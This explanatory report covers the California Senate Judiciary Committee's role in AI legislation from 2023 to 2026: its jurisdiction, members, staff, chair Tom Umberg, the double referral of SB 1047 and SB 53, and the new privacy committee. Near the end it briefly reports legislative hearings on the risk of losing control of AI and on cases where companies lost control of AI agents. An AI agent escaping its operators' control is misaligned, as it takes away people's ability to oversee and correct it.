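# The California Senate Judiciary Committee and AI bills: jurisdiction, members and Tom Umberg's chairmanship

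## The committee, its members and its chair

The California Senate Judiciary Committee is one of about two dozen standing committees of the State Senate, the forty-member upper house of the California Legislature. It ordinarily handles civil law, the courts, privacy and consumer protection. From 2023 to 2025 it was also the Senate's main policy committee for bills on artificial intelligence. Policy committees judge a bill's substance rather than its cost. The best known of the AI bills were Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 proposal on the safety of frontier models (the largest and most capable AI models of their time), and its 2025 successor, SB 53.

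Tom Umberg, a Democrat from Santa Ana in Orange County, has chaired the committee since 2021 and will leave the Senate when the 2027–28 session opens on 7 December 2026. In February 2026, a new committee on privacy and digital technologies replaced Judiciary as the main committee for AI bills. Monique Limón created the new committee in one of her first major moves as the Senate's leader, as Bloomberg Government reported in *New California Senate Leader Limón Spotlights Data Protection* (2025).

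After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate Rules Committee assigns it to one or more policy committees, which hear it in public and vote. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee. The full Senate votes next. If the bill passes, it goes through committees and a floor vote in the Assembly, the lower house. The governor then signs or vetoes bills that both houses have passed.

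SB 11, a bill on AI technology by Senator Angelique Ashby of Sacramento, took six months to pass the Senate. According to the California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025), the official log of every measure, Ashby introduced it on 2 December 2024, the first day of the session. On 29 January the Rules Committee sent it to Judiciary and then Public Safety. Judiciary passed it 12–0 on 1 April, and Public Safety passed it 6–0 three weeks later. On 5 May the Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee holds and then releases or stops together at one hearing. The committee released it with amendments on 23 May, and the Senate passed it 38–0 on 2 June. A week later the Assembly sent it to three committees, including the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which is separate from the Senate's.

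By 19 June 2025, the Senate had passed 600 of the 864 bills senators had introduced that session. A policy committee therefore has more opportunities to influence bills by amending them than by voting them down.

The committee can also decline to hear the bill. Legislators introduce more than 2,000 bills a year, and committee chairs help decide which of them get a public hearing (Precinct Reporter Group News, 2026). The President pro Tempore, who leads the Senate, announces the chairs and members of its committees. The President pro Tempore also chairs the Rules Committee, and so influences both who sits on Judiciary and which bills go there. Umberg has chaired Judiciary under all three Democrats who have led the Senate since the start of 2023: Toni Atkins until February 2024, Mike McGuire until November 2025, and Limón since then.

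Limón announced the 2026 appointments in a 23 December 2025 release, *Senate Leader Limón Announces Leadership and Committee Membership Appointments*. Every standing committee listed has a Democratic chair and a Republican vice chair. Two of the five members of the Rules Committee, John Laird and Eloise Gómez Reyes, also sit on Judiciary.

### Members and party balance

The committee had nine members in 2019–20, eleven in the next two sessions and thirteen in 2025.

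Six of the eleven members in early 2023 had stayed on from the previous session: Umberg, Anna Caballero, María Elena Durazo, Laird, Henry Stern and Wiener. Umberg greeted the other five at the year's first hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*: Scott Wilk, the Republican vice chair, Ben Allen, Ashby, Dave Min and Roger Niello. The only vote that day, on a resolution marking fifty years since *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, was nine to one, with Wilk out of the room. That accounts for all eleven seats and is consistent with a committee of nine Democrats and two Republicans.

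Those were the members in January 2023. The committee still had eleven seats when it voted on SB 1047 in April 2024, but McGuire had become leader two months earlier, and a leader can rearrange committees mid-session, as Limón later did. The January 2023 list therefore can't be relied on to show who voted on the bill.

| Senator | Party | January 2023 | April 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
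| Tom Umberg | Democrat | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Scott Wilk | Republican | Vice chair | – | – |
| Roger Niello | Republican | Member | Vice chair | Vice chair |
| Ben Allen | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| Angelique Ashby | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| Anna Caballero | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| María Elena Durazo | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| John Laird | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
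| Dave Min | Democrat | Member | – | – |
| Henry Stern | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| Suzette Martinez Valladares | Republican | – | Member | Member |
| Aisha Wahab | Democrat | – | Member | Member |
| Akilah Weber Pierson | Democrat | – | Member | Member |
| Jesse Arreguín | Democrat | – | Member | – |
| Eloise Gómez Reyes | Democrat | – | – | Member |
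| **Seats (Democrats–Republicans)** | | **11 (9–2)** | **13 (11–2)** | **13 (11–2)** |

Nine of the eleven were still on the committee in 2025. Niello had become vice chair, and Valladares, who succeeded Wilk in the Senate in December 2024, was now the second Republican. Arreguín was a member in April 2025, but by the end of the year he had left the committee and Reyes had joined. Limón kept the same thirteen members for 2026.

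Both of the added seats went to Democrats. Before the 2026 election, Republicans held ten of the forty seats in the Senate but only two of the thirteen on the committee, too few to stop a bill that the Democrats agreed on. SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, left the committee 11–2 on 29 April 2025. That matches the party split, although the California State Senate log does not list votes by name. SB 11, another AI bill, received twelve votes, and because the committee had only eleven Democrats, at least one Republican must have voted for it.

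Wiener was a member of the committee in 2025, when it heard his bill SB 53. This was not unusual, because a third of the Senate sat on the committee and it heard many of its own members' bills. Others that year included Ashby's SB 11, Weber Pierson's SB 503 on AI in health care, and Wahab's SB 384 against price-fixing algorithms. Wiener's own vote mattered little, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans by nine on the thirteen-member committee. If membership helped him, it was probably because he knew the chair and the staff well.

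### Staff and workload

Five lawyers and two assistants served the thirteen senators at the end of 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summaries* (2025) lists Margie Estrada, the chief counsel; Christian Kurpiewski, her deputy; the counsel Amanda Mattson, Allison Whitt Meredith and Ian Dougherty; and the assistants Erica Porter and Ryan Samoville. None of the lawyers' titles mentions technology, though some of them may have known the subject.

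The committee staff's main product is the committee analysis, a public report on a bill, published before its hearing, with the arguments of both sides and suggested changes. Under the instructions in force in 2021–22, outside groups had to send position letters by noon on the Tuesday before the hearing, a full week ahead for a Tuesday hearing, and the staff did not promise to reflect later letters in the analysis. A company or campaign group that learned of an AI bill a few days before the hearing could still testify, but the analysis might not include its objections.

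The committee received 380 measures in 2025, an average of 76 per lawyer. They included Senate bills, Assembly bills that had moved to the Senate, and some resolutions. Legislators introduce more than 2,000 bills a year, so the committee probably receives slightly less than a fifth of all California legislation.

AI was a small part of that load. The 2025 list includes bills on restricting roosters and on State Bar licence fees, and its consumer protection chapter covers gift certificates as well as companion chatbots, the subject of Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. The lawyers who analysed bills on frontier models were also analysing bills on home-repair contracts and jury selection rules in the same weeks, so they had to divide their attention.

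### Tom Umberg

Tom Umberg was born in Cincinnati in 1955 and earned a law degree in San Francisco in 1980. He is a retired army colonel and a former federal prosecutor. His campaign says he served three tours overseas and led anti-corruption operations in Afghanistan. On election day in 1988, he was the federal prosecutor on duty when reports came in that people dressed as police were keeping Latino voters from the polls in Santa Ana. He later said this was why he went into politics.

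Umberg won an Assembly seat in 1990, beating the Republican incumbent, Curt Pringle, with 51.9 per cent of the vote, and was re-elected in 1992. In 1994 he gave up the seat to run for attorney general of California, but lost to the Republican Dan Lungren by 53.9 per cent to 39.5. He went into private practice, then served under President Clinton from 1997 to 2000 as a deputy director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, where he worked on cutting the supply of illegal drugs.

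Umberg lost the Democratic primary for state insurance commissioner in 2002, returned to the Assembly for a third and last term in 2004, and lost a State Senate primary to Lou Correa in 2006. In 2007 he came third in the race for a seat on the Orange County Board of Supervisors, which Janet Nguyen won. He challenged Nguyen again in 2018, for her State Senate seat. He trailed by 19 points on election night but won by about 3,200 votes out of more than 260,000.

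In his first Senate term, Umberg chaired the elections committee. He was also a member of the Judiciary Committee, then chaired by Hannah-Beth Jackson, according to the committee's 2019–20 home page, *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary*. Jackson left the Senate at the end of 2020, and Umberg became chair in 2021. The 2021–22 version of the page lists him first among the members. The position also gave him a seat on the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts. Umberg, a trial lawyer, had already chaired the committee for two years before the period in which it became the Senate's main venue for AI.

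He was still chair on 1 September 2026, when his office published *Umberg Legislation Advances to Governor's Desk* (2026), a list of his last bills to pass the Legislature. Term limits kept him from running for the Senate again, so he ran for the State Board of Equalization, an elected board that oversees the property tax system and some other taxes, as CBS News explained in *California voters to decide on Board of Equalization members* (2026). His district, the fourth, covers Orange, San Diego, Riverside and Imperial counties and part of San Bernardino, and has about 5.9 million registered voters. In a partial count of the crowded June primary, dated 9 June, the California Secretary of State's *Board of Equalization District 4* (2026) showed Umberg with 20.7 per cent and two other Democrats, Cody Petterson and Martín Arías, with 18.4 and 14.1 per cent.

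Umberg won the seat on 3 November and takes office on 4 January 2027. Also on 3 November, voters in his Senate district elected Avelino Valencia, a Democratic Assembly member and former Anaheim city councilman, to succeed him. The secretary of state has until 11 December to certify the results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

Umberg and four other members are leaving the committee. Allen and Caballero had also reached their term limits, Durazo and Wahab ran for other offices, and all four of their districts elected new senators. Limón therefore has five of the committee's thirteen seats to fill. Niello, the vice chair, narrowly held his district, by about 4,500 votes out of 405,000 in the unofficial count. As of 5 December 2026, Limón had not announced who will chair the Judiciary Committee in the 2027–28 session.

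## Why AI bills went to Judiciary, and what changed in 2026

Until February 2026, the Senate's rules did not assign AI to any committee. Rule 12 of the standing rules lists the subjects each committee handles. The California State Senate's *Senate Resolution No. 4* (2024), which senators adopted by 29 votes to 9 on the first day of the 2025–26 session, contains that session's version. None of the rule's 23 committee entries mentions artificial intelligence, and the word "technology" appears only once, in the entry for the committee on energy, utilities and communications. AI bills went to Judiciary because most of them also dealt with subjects that the committee already handled.

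### The committee's jurisdiction

Rule 12 gives Judiciary four groups of bills:

- bills amending the Civil Code, the Code of Civil Procedure, the Evidence Code, the Family Code or the Probate Code
- bills on courts, judges and court staff
- bills on liens, claims and unclaimed property
- bills on privacy and consumer protection

This wording is years older than the AI bills. The same text appears on the committee's *Welcome to Senate Judiciary Committee*, an undated page from Hannah-Beth Jackson's time as chair. The committee had seven members then, which puts the page before 2019.

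Bills on civil liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else, come to the committee because of the codes they amend, as the list does not include liability itself. The Civil Code holds much of California's basic law on contracts, property and injuries, and the Code of Civil Procedure holds the rules for lawsuits. A bill that lets people sue an AI company, or takes away one of the company's defences, will often amend one of the two. The committee's staff also treat liability as one of their subjects and include a chapter on it in their yearly bill summaries.

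Rule 12 guides the Senate Rules Committee but is "not binding" on it. The Rules Committee can send a bill to a committee whose entry in the rule doesn't cover it, or pass over one whose entry does. The rule's text can therefore explain why AI bills tended to go to Judiciary, but it isn't enough to establish why any particular bill did.

The referral of SB 11, Angelique Ashby's bill on AI impersonation, followed the rule closely. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would have applied the right of publicity, which lets people sue over the use of their name or face, to AI-generated likenesses. It would also have required the Judicial Council to review how AI affects evidence in court. Judiciary handles both subjects. The bill also dealt with the crime of false impersonation, and Rule 12 sends criminal law to Public Safety, the bill's second committee.

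### Liability, privacy and consumer protection

AB 316, by Assembly member Maggie Krell, came to the committee as a liability bill. It became law in 2025 and bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, for example, the company that runs it can't escape a lawsuit by arguing that the robot acted on its own, though it can still raise other defences. The law is in the Civil Code, close to the general rule on negligence, so AB 316 belonged in Judiciary even though Rule 12 doesn't mention liability.

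Other AI bills came to Judiciary because they dealt with personal data. SB 468, by Senator Josh Becker, would have required businesses that process personal information with high-risk AI systems to protect that information and maintain a security programme. The committee's analysis of the bill, *High-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2025), describes such systems as increasingly common in employment, housing, education and health care. SB 468 was still in the Appropriations Committee at the end of 2025.

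Privacy bills often fell under Judiciary's jurisdiction both because of their subject and because the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is in the Civil Code. AB 566, by Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, amended that act to require web browsers to offer a setting that lets users tell businesses they are opting out of the sale or sharing of their data. The bill went to the same committee and the same few lawyers as AI bills, though it isn't an AI bill itself.

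Steve Padilla's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. The companies that run them must now have protocols to prevent the worst outcomes. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also make certain disclosures and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The bill put these duties in the Business and Professions Code, which isn't one of Judiciary's five codes, so it fell within the committee's jurisdiction only because its subject was consumer protection.

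### AI bills in 2025

The committee's 2025 summaries include a chapter on online platforms and digital technology, which covers 43 bills. Seventeen of these are AI bills, counting any bill whose summary mentions AI, automated decision systems or companion chatbots. They make up 4.5 per cent of the 380 measures the committee received that year.

A looser rule would add six bills from the chapter: AB 410 on bots, AB 502 on deceptive election media, and four on pricing algorithms (SB 52, SB 295, SB 384 and AB 325). That would bring the total to 23, or 6 per cent. Neither count includes Umberg's SB 47, which is in another chapter. That bill required an audit of the February 2025 bar exam, including the use of AI in creating it.

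The staff also put most of the seventeen bills in at least one other chapter, which gives a rough idea of what they thought each bill was about.

| Other chapter | AI bills | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | SB 11 (impersonation), SB 243 (companion chatbots), SB 420 and AB 1018 (automated decisions), AB 853 (labelling AI content), AB 1064 (chatbots for children), AB 1405 (AI auditors) | 7 |
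| Privacy and cybersecurity | SB 53 (frontier models), SB 468 (personal data), AB 621 (deepfake pornography), AB 979 (cyber defence) | 4 |
| Civil procedure or tort liability | AB 316 (AI as a legal defence), SB 813 (private certification of AI) | 2 |
| None of these | SB 7 (employment), SB 503 (bias in health care), AB 412 (copyright), AB 489 (AI posing as licensed clinicians) | 4 |

Consumer protection was the most common category, and liability was the least common. The table probably understates liability, because the staff filed AB 621 under privacy even though it strengthens the right of people shown in deepfake pornography to sue. They also filed SB 53 under privacy, although it is mainly about frontier model safety and whistleblower protection, which had no chapter.

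### SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good test of how far the codes explain the referrals, because it didn't amend any of Judiciary's five codes. According to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), it would have added a chapter to the Business and Professions Code and two sections to the Government Code. The Rules Committee still sent it to Judiciary and the Governmental Organization Committee (G.O.) on 14 February 2024, a week after Wiener introduced it.

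SB 1047 went to G.O. because it would have created a new state office, and that committee handles bills on the organisation of state government. It must have gone to Judiciary because of its subject. Protecting the public from a dangerous product is close to consumer protection, and the bill would have let the attorney general sue developers, which is a question of civil liability.

The Rules Committee could also have defended sending SB 1047 to the Business, Professions and Economic Development Committee. Rule 12 gives that committee bills on business practices, licensing and regulation, and SB 1047 would have regulated an industry through the Business and Professions Code. The choice of Judiciary suggests that the Rules Committee saw the bill as mainly about legal responsibility for harm.

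Other Senate committees were also interested in AI at the time. A week after the referral, the Governmental Organization Committee and a budget subcommittee held a joint hearing on AI, mostly on its use in the public sector. Senator Bill Dodd opened the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

The Assembly already had a more natural place for AI bills in its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the Senate, Judiciary did the work of both that committee and the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Assembly privacy committee handles privacy, data security, information technology and consumer protection, and oversees the state's Department of Technology, according to its *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*. AI isn't named there either, but the remit covers a wide range of technology issues.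 The committee held informational hearings on AI in 2018 and 2024. At the 2024 hearing, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that defining AI had long been a challenge for its members, according to a CalMatters transcript.

### The new committee

Limón's December 2025 appointments gave the Senate a similar committee, the Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, starting on 1 February 2026. She presented it mainly as a privacy committee, telling Bloomberg Government that it would work on a variety of privacy issues, including some outside technology. The article gave insurance and health care as examples of areas where the committee would examine the handling of personal data. Limón's own 2025 bill on privacy in insurance, SB 354, was still in an Assembly committee at the end of that year.

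The Senate then had to change Rule 12. Ashby, a Judiciary member whom Limón had just made majority leader, introduced the amendment, SR 74, on 26 January. Senators adopted it 39–0 three days later, according to BillTrack50's *SR74* (2026). The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Relative to the Standing Rules of the Senate* (2026) shows that Umberg voted for it, although it meant his committee would no longer be the main one for AI bills.

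*Welcome to the Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* lists artificial intelligence in the new Senate committee's jurisdiction, along with data privacy, digital and information technologies, and the protection and security of personal information. The committee also handles bills on the Department of Technology and the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator. A bill on frontier models therefore now has an obvious committee even if it has no link to consumer law or lawsuits.

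Christopher Cabaldon, a Democrat from Yolo County and a former mayor of West Sacramento, chairs the new committee. Brian Jones, a Republican from San Diego, is vice chair. The other seven members are Umberg, Wiener, Eloise Gómez Reyes, Lena Gonzalez, Jerry McNerney, Steve Padilla and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, the second Republican. Umberg, Wiener and Reyes also sit on Judiciary, so a third of the new committee's members can vote on a bill in both committees. Reyes and Jones also sit on the Rules Committee.

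McNerney, Padilla and Wiener, all members of the new committee, wrote five of the eight Senate bills in the 2025 count (SB 7, SB 53, SB 243, SB 420 and SB 813). Senators who have written AI bills therefore make up a larger share of the new committee than they did of Judiciary, which may make the new committee friendlier to such bills.

Judiciary also lost one of its most experienced lawyers when Christian Kurpiewski, its deputy chief counsel, became the new committee's chief consultant, the head of its staff. He had probably written the SB 468 analysis, since it carries the initials CK and none of Judiciary's other lawyers had those initials. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 21 April lists four lawyers, one fewer than at the end of 2025. Kurpiewski has only two assistants in his new post.

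### What Judiciary kept

On paper, the two committees' jurisdictions overlap. In the summer of 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee's home page still had the old text, with the same five codes and "privacy and consumer protection". This is weak evidence that the jurisdictions still overlap under the rule, because the page also had a 2023 notice about the end of pandemic procedures, and staff may not have updated the rest.

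Despite its name, the new committee doesn't seem to have taken over all of consumer protection. Its listed jurisdiction includes consumer protection only in connection with personal information, so bills on gift certificates or home-repair contracts would presumably stay with Judiciary.

Judiciary kept a role in some AI and privacy bills, hearing them after the new committee. At the new committee's first hearing, on 6 April, Umberg raised concerns about free speech during the debate on SB 923, a privacy bill by Becker. He said that the bill was coming to Judiciary next, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Becker replied that the concerns were about another of his bills, SB 1142, on digital replicas, which are realistic copies of a person's face or voice. Judiciary's lawyers are familiar with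 constitutional rights and lawsuits, so it makes sense for the committee to keep hearing bills that raise them.

### The new committee's first year

The first hearing included bills on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct dealings with. Cabaldon's SB 1106 would cut the time brokers have to act on deletion requests from 45 days to 30. Becker's SB 923 would let people ask a business to delete all the personal information it holds about them, including what it bought from others. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 923 unless Becker amended it. Jones declined to vote on either bill but didn't oppose them.

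SB 1142 was more directly about AI. Becker told the committee that people had used Grok, the AI system on Elon Musk's social network X, to make pornographic images of real women and children. He also described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering company Arup transferred more than $25 million after a video meeting where every other participant was a digital replica. Becker accepted the committee's amendments.

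The committee held seven bill hearings in its first year, three in April and four in June. On 21 October it held a hearing on AI risks, titled "Understanding the Contours of the AI Threatscape". The committee's *Hearings* (2026) includes a staff background paper and four outside contributions. Joshua Achiam, an AI safety researcher known for his work at OpenAI, covered development timelines and risks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covered public information about the risk of losing control of AI. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, proposed frontier AI safety policies for California, and the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski gave an overview of the threats.

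The Assembly's privacy committee held its own hearing six days later, on the results of SB 53. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that committee members questioned company executives and experts about cases where companies had lost control of AI agents. Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills as soon as the Legislature returned.

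Those bills will also need a committee in the Senate. SR 74 changed the rules only for the 2025–26 session, so the new committee will continue only if the 2027–28 rules include it. The Senate adopted its last two sets of standing rules on the opening days of new sessions. If the next set includes the committee, Bauer-Kahan's bills will probably go there first.

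## How a bill passes through two committees

The Senate Rules Committee sends many bills to two policy committees, which hear them one after the other. This is called double referral. Both committees must pass the bill before it can go to the Appropriations Committee or the Senate floor. SB 1047 and SB 53 both went to Judiciary and the Governmental Organization Committee (G.O.), but in opposite orders.

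Double referral is common. As a rough measure, 26 of 55 bills in three parts of the California State Senate's 2024 log (SB 1036 to 1052, SB 1061 to 1078 and SB 1148 to 1167) were referred to two policy committees. Judiciary was one of the two for 12 of those bills, and the second committee for 8 of the 12.

### Referral and scheduling

When the Rules Committee sends a bill to two committees, it also decides which one hears it first. Both committees then have to hear the bill after a waiting period and before a deadline. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and committees couldn't act on it until 9 March, because new bills have to be public for about a month first. Policy committees had until 26 April to pass Senate bills that would cost the state money, which left just under seven weeks for both hearings.

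If a bill misses the deadline in the first year of a session, legislators can hold it over to the second year as a two-year bill. A bill that misses the deadline in the second year usually dies. Legislators considered SB 1047 in the second year of its session and SB 53 in the first year of its session.

To save time, the second committee can schedule its hearing before the first has voted. These hearings appear in the log as "pending receipt". On 9 April 2024, for example, Judiciary set a hearing for 23 April on SB 1037, a housing bill by Wiener that the Housing Committee wasn't due to hear until 16 April. Housing passed it 7–2 and Judiciary passed it 9–2 a week later. Committees have to announce hearings several days ahead, so without the early booking the bill might have run out of time.

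Such bookings become more common as the deadline approaches. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) for 16 April lists at least thirteen new ones, four of them in Judiciary. One was for SB 894, Dave Min's bill on sexual exploitation by clergy. Its first committee held the bill in committee that same day, so it did not move on to Judiciary.

### Amendments when time is short

When a committee passes a bill "as amended", the Senate has to read it a second time, add the amendments and print the new text before the bill goes to the next committee. This took six days for SB 1047 after Judiciary's vote and two days for SB 53 after G.O.'s.

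If the second hearing is only a few days away, the first committee can pass the bill unchanged, on the understanding that the author will make the agreed changes in the second committee. Authors can amend their own bills in the second committee without a hearing or a vote. This probably happened with two bills in April 2024, Steven Bradford's SB 1109 on cannabis licences and Ashby's SB 1452 on architects. Each bill left its first committee unamended, and its author amended it on the day it was logged as arriving in Judiciary, though the log gives no reason for the timing.

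The drawback is that the first committee has already voted by then, so it has to rely on the author to keep the agreement and on the second committee's staff to check the new text.

### Withdrawn referrals

The Senate can also cancel a referral. SB 1048, a land use bill by Brian Jones, passed the Local Government Committee 6–0 on 3 April 2024. The next day the Senate withdrew it from Judiciary, its second committee, and sent it towards a floor vote. It became law in June. The Senate also withdrew SB 1041, on licences for physician assistants, from the Health Committee that April, but the bill then died in Appropriations.

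The Senate instead cancelled the first referral of SB 518, Akilah Weber Pierson's 2025 bill to create a state bureau for descendants of enslaved people. According to LegiPlex (2025), Weber Pierson cancelled a G.O. hearing set for 25 March. On 7 April she amended the bill, and the Senate withdrew it from G.O. and sent it to Judiciary, which passed it 11–2 on 22 April. G.O. never voted on the bill, even though new state offices are one of the committee's main subjects.

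### What G.O. handles

The California Senate's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*, a page from the 2015–16 session, lists the committee's subjects as the organisation of state government, horse racing, gambling, the National Guard, alcohol, emergencies and the use of state-controlled land. The committee also reviews bills that another committee has already considered, to look at "any question relating to state government". This fits SB 1047, which went to Judiciary first.

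AI was a small part of the Senate Governmental Organization (G.O.) Committee's work. Its *2023–24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 43 bills on alcohol alone. AI bills appear under "State Agencies", including SB 313, committee chair Bill Dodd's proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence. The committee had two consultants and one assistant for its fifteen members.

The part of SB 1047 that most concerned G.O. was the Frontier Model Division, a proposed office in the state's Department of Technology. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. The division would have issued guidance to developers and reviewed their yearly reports on whether they were following the law.

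The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create it. The bill's Government Code sections covered the division and CalCompute, and its Business and Professions Code sections covered the safety duties of AI developers. In theory, G.O. could have concentrated on the Government Code sections and left the safety duties to Judiciary.

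Later versions of the bill moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, under a new board, according to the bill summaries on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In August 2024 Wiener removed the division and kept only the board.

### SB 1047 in the Senate

Judiciary passed SB 1047 on 2 April 2024 by 9 votes to 0. All nine Democrats voted for it, and both Republicans, Scott Wilk and Roger Niello, didn't vote, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Since January 2023, Wiener had left the committee and Aisha Wahab had joined, so he couldn't vote there on his own bill.

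The amended text came out on 8 April, a day before G.O. met. G.O. normally meets on the second and fourth Tuesdays of the month, so its next regular hearing was on 23 April, three days before the deadline. If G.O. had postponed that hearing, Wiener would have needed a special hearing or a waiver of the rules.

On 16 April Wiener amended the bill again. He later told G.O. that he had agreed to changes after an exchange with Umberg at the Judiciary hearing, and these were probably the 16 April amendments. Outside groups had little time to respond. According to the 2021–22 version of the California Senate page on G.O., position letters were due five business days before a hearing. If that rule still applied, letters on the new text were due the day it came out.

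Dodd and Wilk, G.O.'s vice chair, were the only committee members in the room when Wiener began to present the bill, according to the CalMatters transcript. Dodd soon left to present his own bill in another committee, and Wilk took over. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke mostly about CalCompute. She said Stanford's main AI lab had only 68 specialised chips, while Meta planned to buy 350,000.

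Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. He argued that its terms were too vague to follow and that it would make developers liable even when other people had broken a model's safeguards. He also wanted the state to wait for federal safety standards.

Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, asked whether developers were taking security seriously enough. None of the members asked about the Frontier Model Division, although it was the main reason the bill was in front of them. Wilk said he had abstained in Judiciary because much of the subject was "over our heads." He had since read a lot about AI and now thought it potentially very dangerous, so he would vote for the bill.

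The committee passed it 11–0. Members voted as they came and went during the morning, and four of the fifteen didn't vote.

On 6 May the Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file. It released the bill with amendments on 16 May by 5 votes to 0, and Open States again shows two Republicans not voting. The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

According to FastDemocracy, the bill then went through two Assembly policy committees, the full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

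### SB 53 in the Senate

SB 53 also went to G.O., which heard it before Judiciary did. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives the full history. The bill moved through the Senate more easily than SB 1047, as the table shows.

| Step | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February | 7 January |
| Referred to two policy committees | 14 February | 12 March |
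| First committee | Judiciary, 2 April: 9–0 | G.O., 25 March: 13–0 |
| Second committee | G.O., 23 April: 11–0 | Judiciary, 8 April: 13–0 |
| Suspense file | 6 May | 21 April |
| Appropriations vote | 16 May: 5–0 | 23 May: 6–0 |
| Senate vote | 21 May: 32–1 | 28 May: 37–0 |

Judiciary recommended SB 53 for the consent calendar, a list of uncontested bills that pass together without debate. All thirteen members voted for it, including Wiener and both Republicans, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for the full Senate. No Republican on Judiciary had voted for SB 1047 a year earlier.

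SB 53 was a much smaller bill at that point. *CalCompute* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, describes two main parts. One set up a consortium to plan the public computing cluster, and the other protected whistleblowers who reported critical risks from AI models. The first was a natural subject for G.O. and the second for Judiciary.

Wiener added the main safety rules in July, after the bill had reached the Assembly, including a requirement that large developers publish their safety frameworks. The two Senate policy committees had therefore finished with the bill before it contained the provisions it is best known for. In September the Senate accepted the Assembly's version 29–8, a much closer vote than in May, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

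The Assembly can send a bill back to committee to review late changes. It did this with SB 53 after Wiener amended the bill on the Assembly floor on 5 September, and the Assembly's privacy committee passed it 12–1 six days later.

### Other AI bills with two committees

Judiciary shared AI bills with several committees, and could come first or second.

| Bill | Subject | First committee | Second committee |
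|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 (2024) | Standards for AI that the state buys | G.O. | Judiciary |
| SB 893 (2024) | State AI research hub | G.O. | Judiciary |
| SB 896 (2024) | State agencies' use of generative AI | G.O. | Judiciary |
| SB 942 (2024) | Labelling AI content | Judiciary | G.O. |
| SB 11 (2025) | AI impersonation | Judiciary | Public Safety |
| SB 898 (2026) | Connected consumer products | Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection | Judiciary |

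Committee papers show the order in which the four 2024 bills went through the two committees. Judiciary's late-March analysis of SB 1047 lists SB 892, SB 893 and SB 896 as in G.O. and SB 942 as in Judiciary. All four were on the agenda in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *April 16, 2024 Bill Hearing* (2024), and G.O. voted on SB 942 a week later. The three bills that had started in G.O. each passed Appropriations 7–0 on 16 May, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee (2024).

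The order seems to depend on a bill's main subject. SB 892, SB 893 and SB 896 dealt with the state government's own AI projects and purchases, and went to G.O. first. SB 942 and SB 1047 mainly regulated private companies, and went to Judiciary first. SB 53 also fits the pattern, since the computing cluster was a large part of the bill when it reached G.O.

In 2026 the new privacy committee began holding the first hearing. SB 898, Weber Pierson's bill on connected consumer products, was on its agenda for 13 April and on a Judiciary agenda later that month. SB 898 isn't clearly an AI bill, but the 13 April agenda also included Becker's SB 1000 on AI transparency and Ashby's SB 1111 on digital replicas.

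### Benefits and costs of a second hearing

A second hearing puts a bill in front of more senators. The two committees that heard SB 1047 shared only two members, Ashby and Wilk, and together included 24 of the 40 senators. A second hearing also gives members time to learn about a subject. Wilk abstained at the first hearing and voted for the bill at the second, three weeks later.

The usual argument for double referral is that each committee brings its own expertise, and SB 1047 supports that argument only weakly. The Governmental Organization Committee knew about state agencies, but its members spent the hearing on AI safety in general, which Judiciary had already covered. The committee's staff may have looked more closely than its members did at the state division the bill proposed.

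The extra time between hearings was probably more useful. Wiener had agreed on changes with Umberg, and the extra time let him make them before the bill reached Appropriations. If the bill had gone to only one policy committee, he could still have made the changes there or on the Senate floor, but senators would have had no second policy hearing to ask about them.

The main drawback of a second committee is the extra time it takes. Bill authors have to bring their witnesses back, opponents have to write new letters, and one postponed hearing can push a bill past the deadline. In a committee like Governmental Organization (G.O.), which usually meets only twice a month, a bill can have just a few days to spare.

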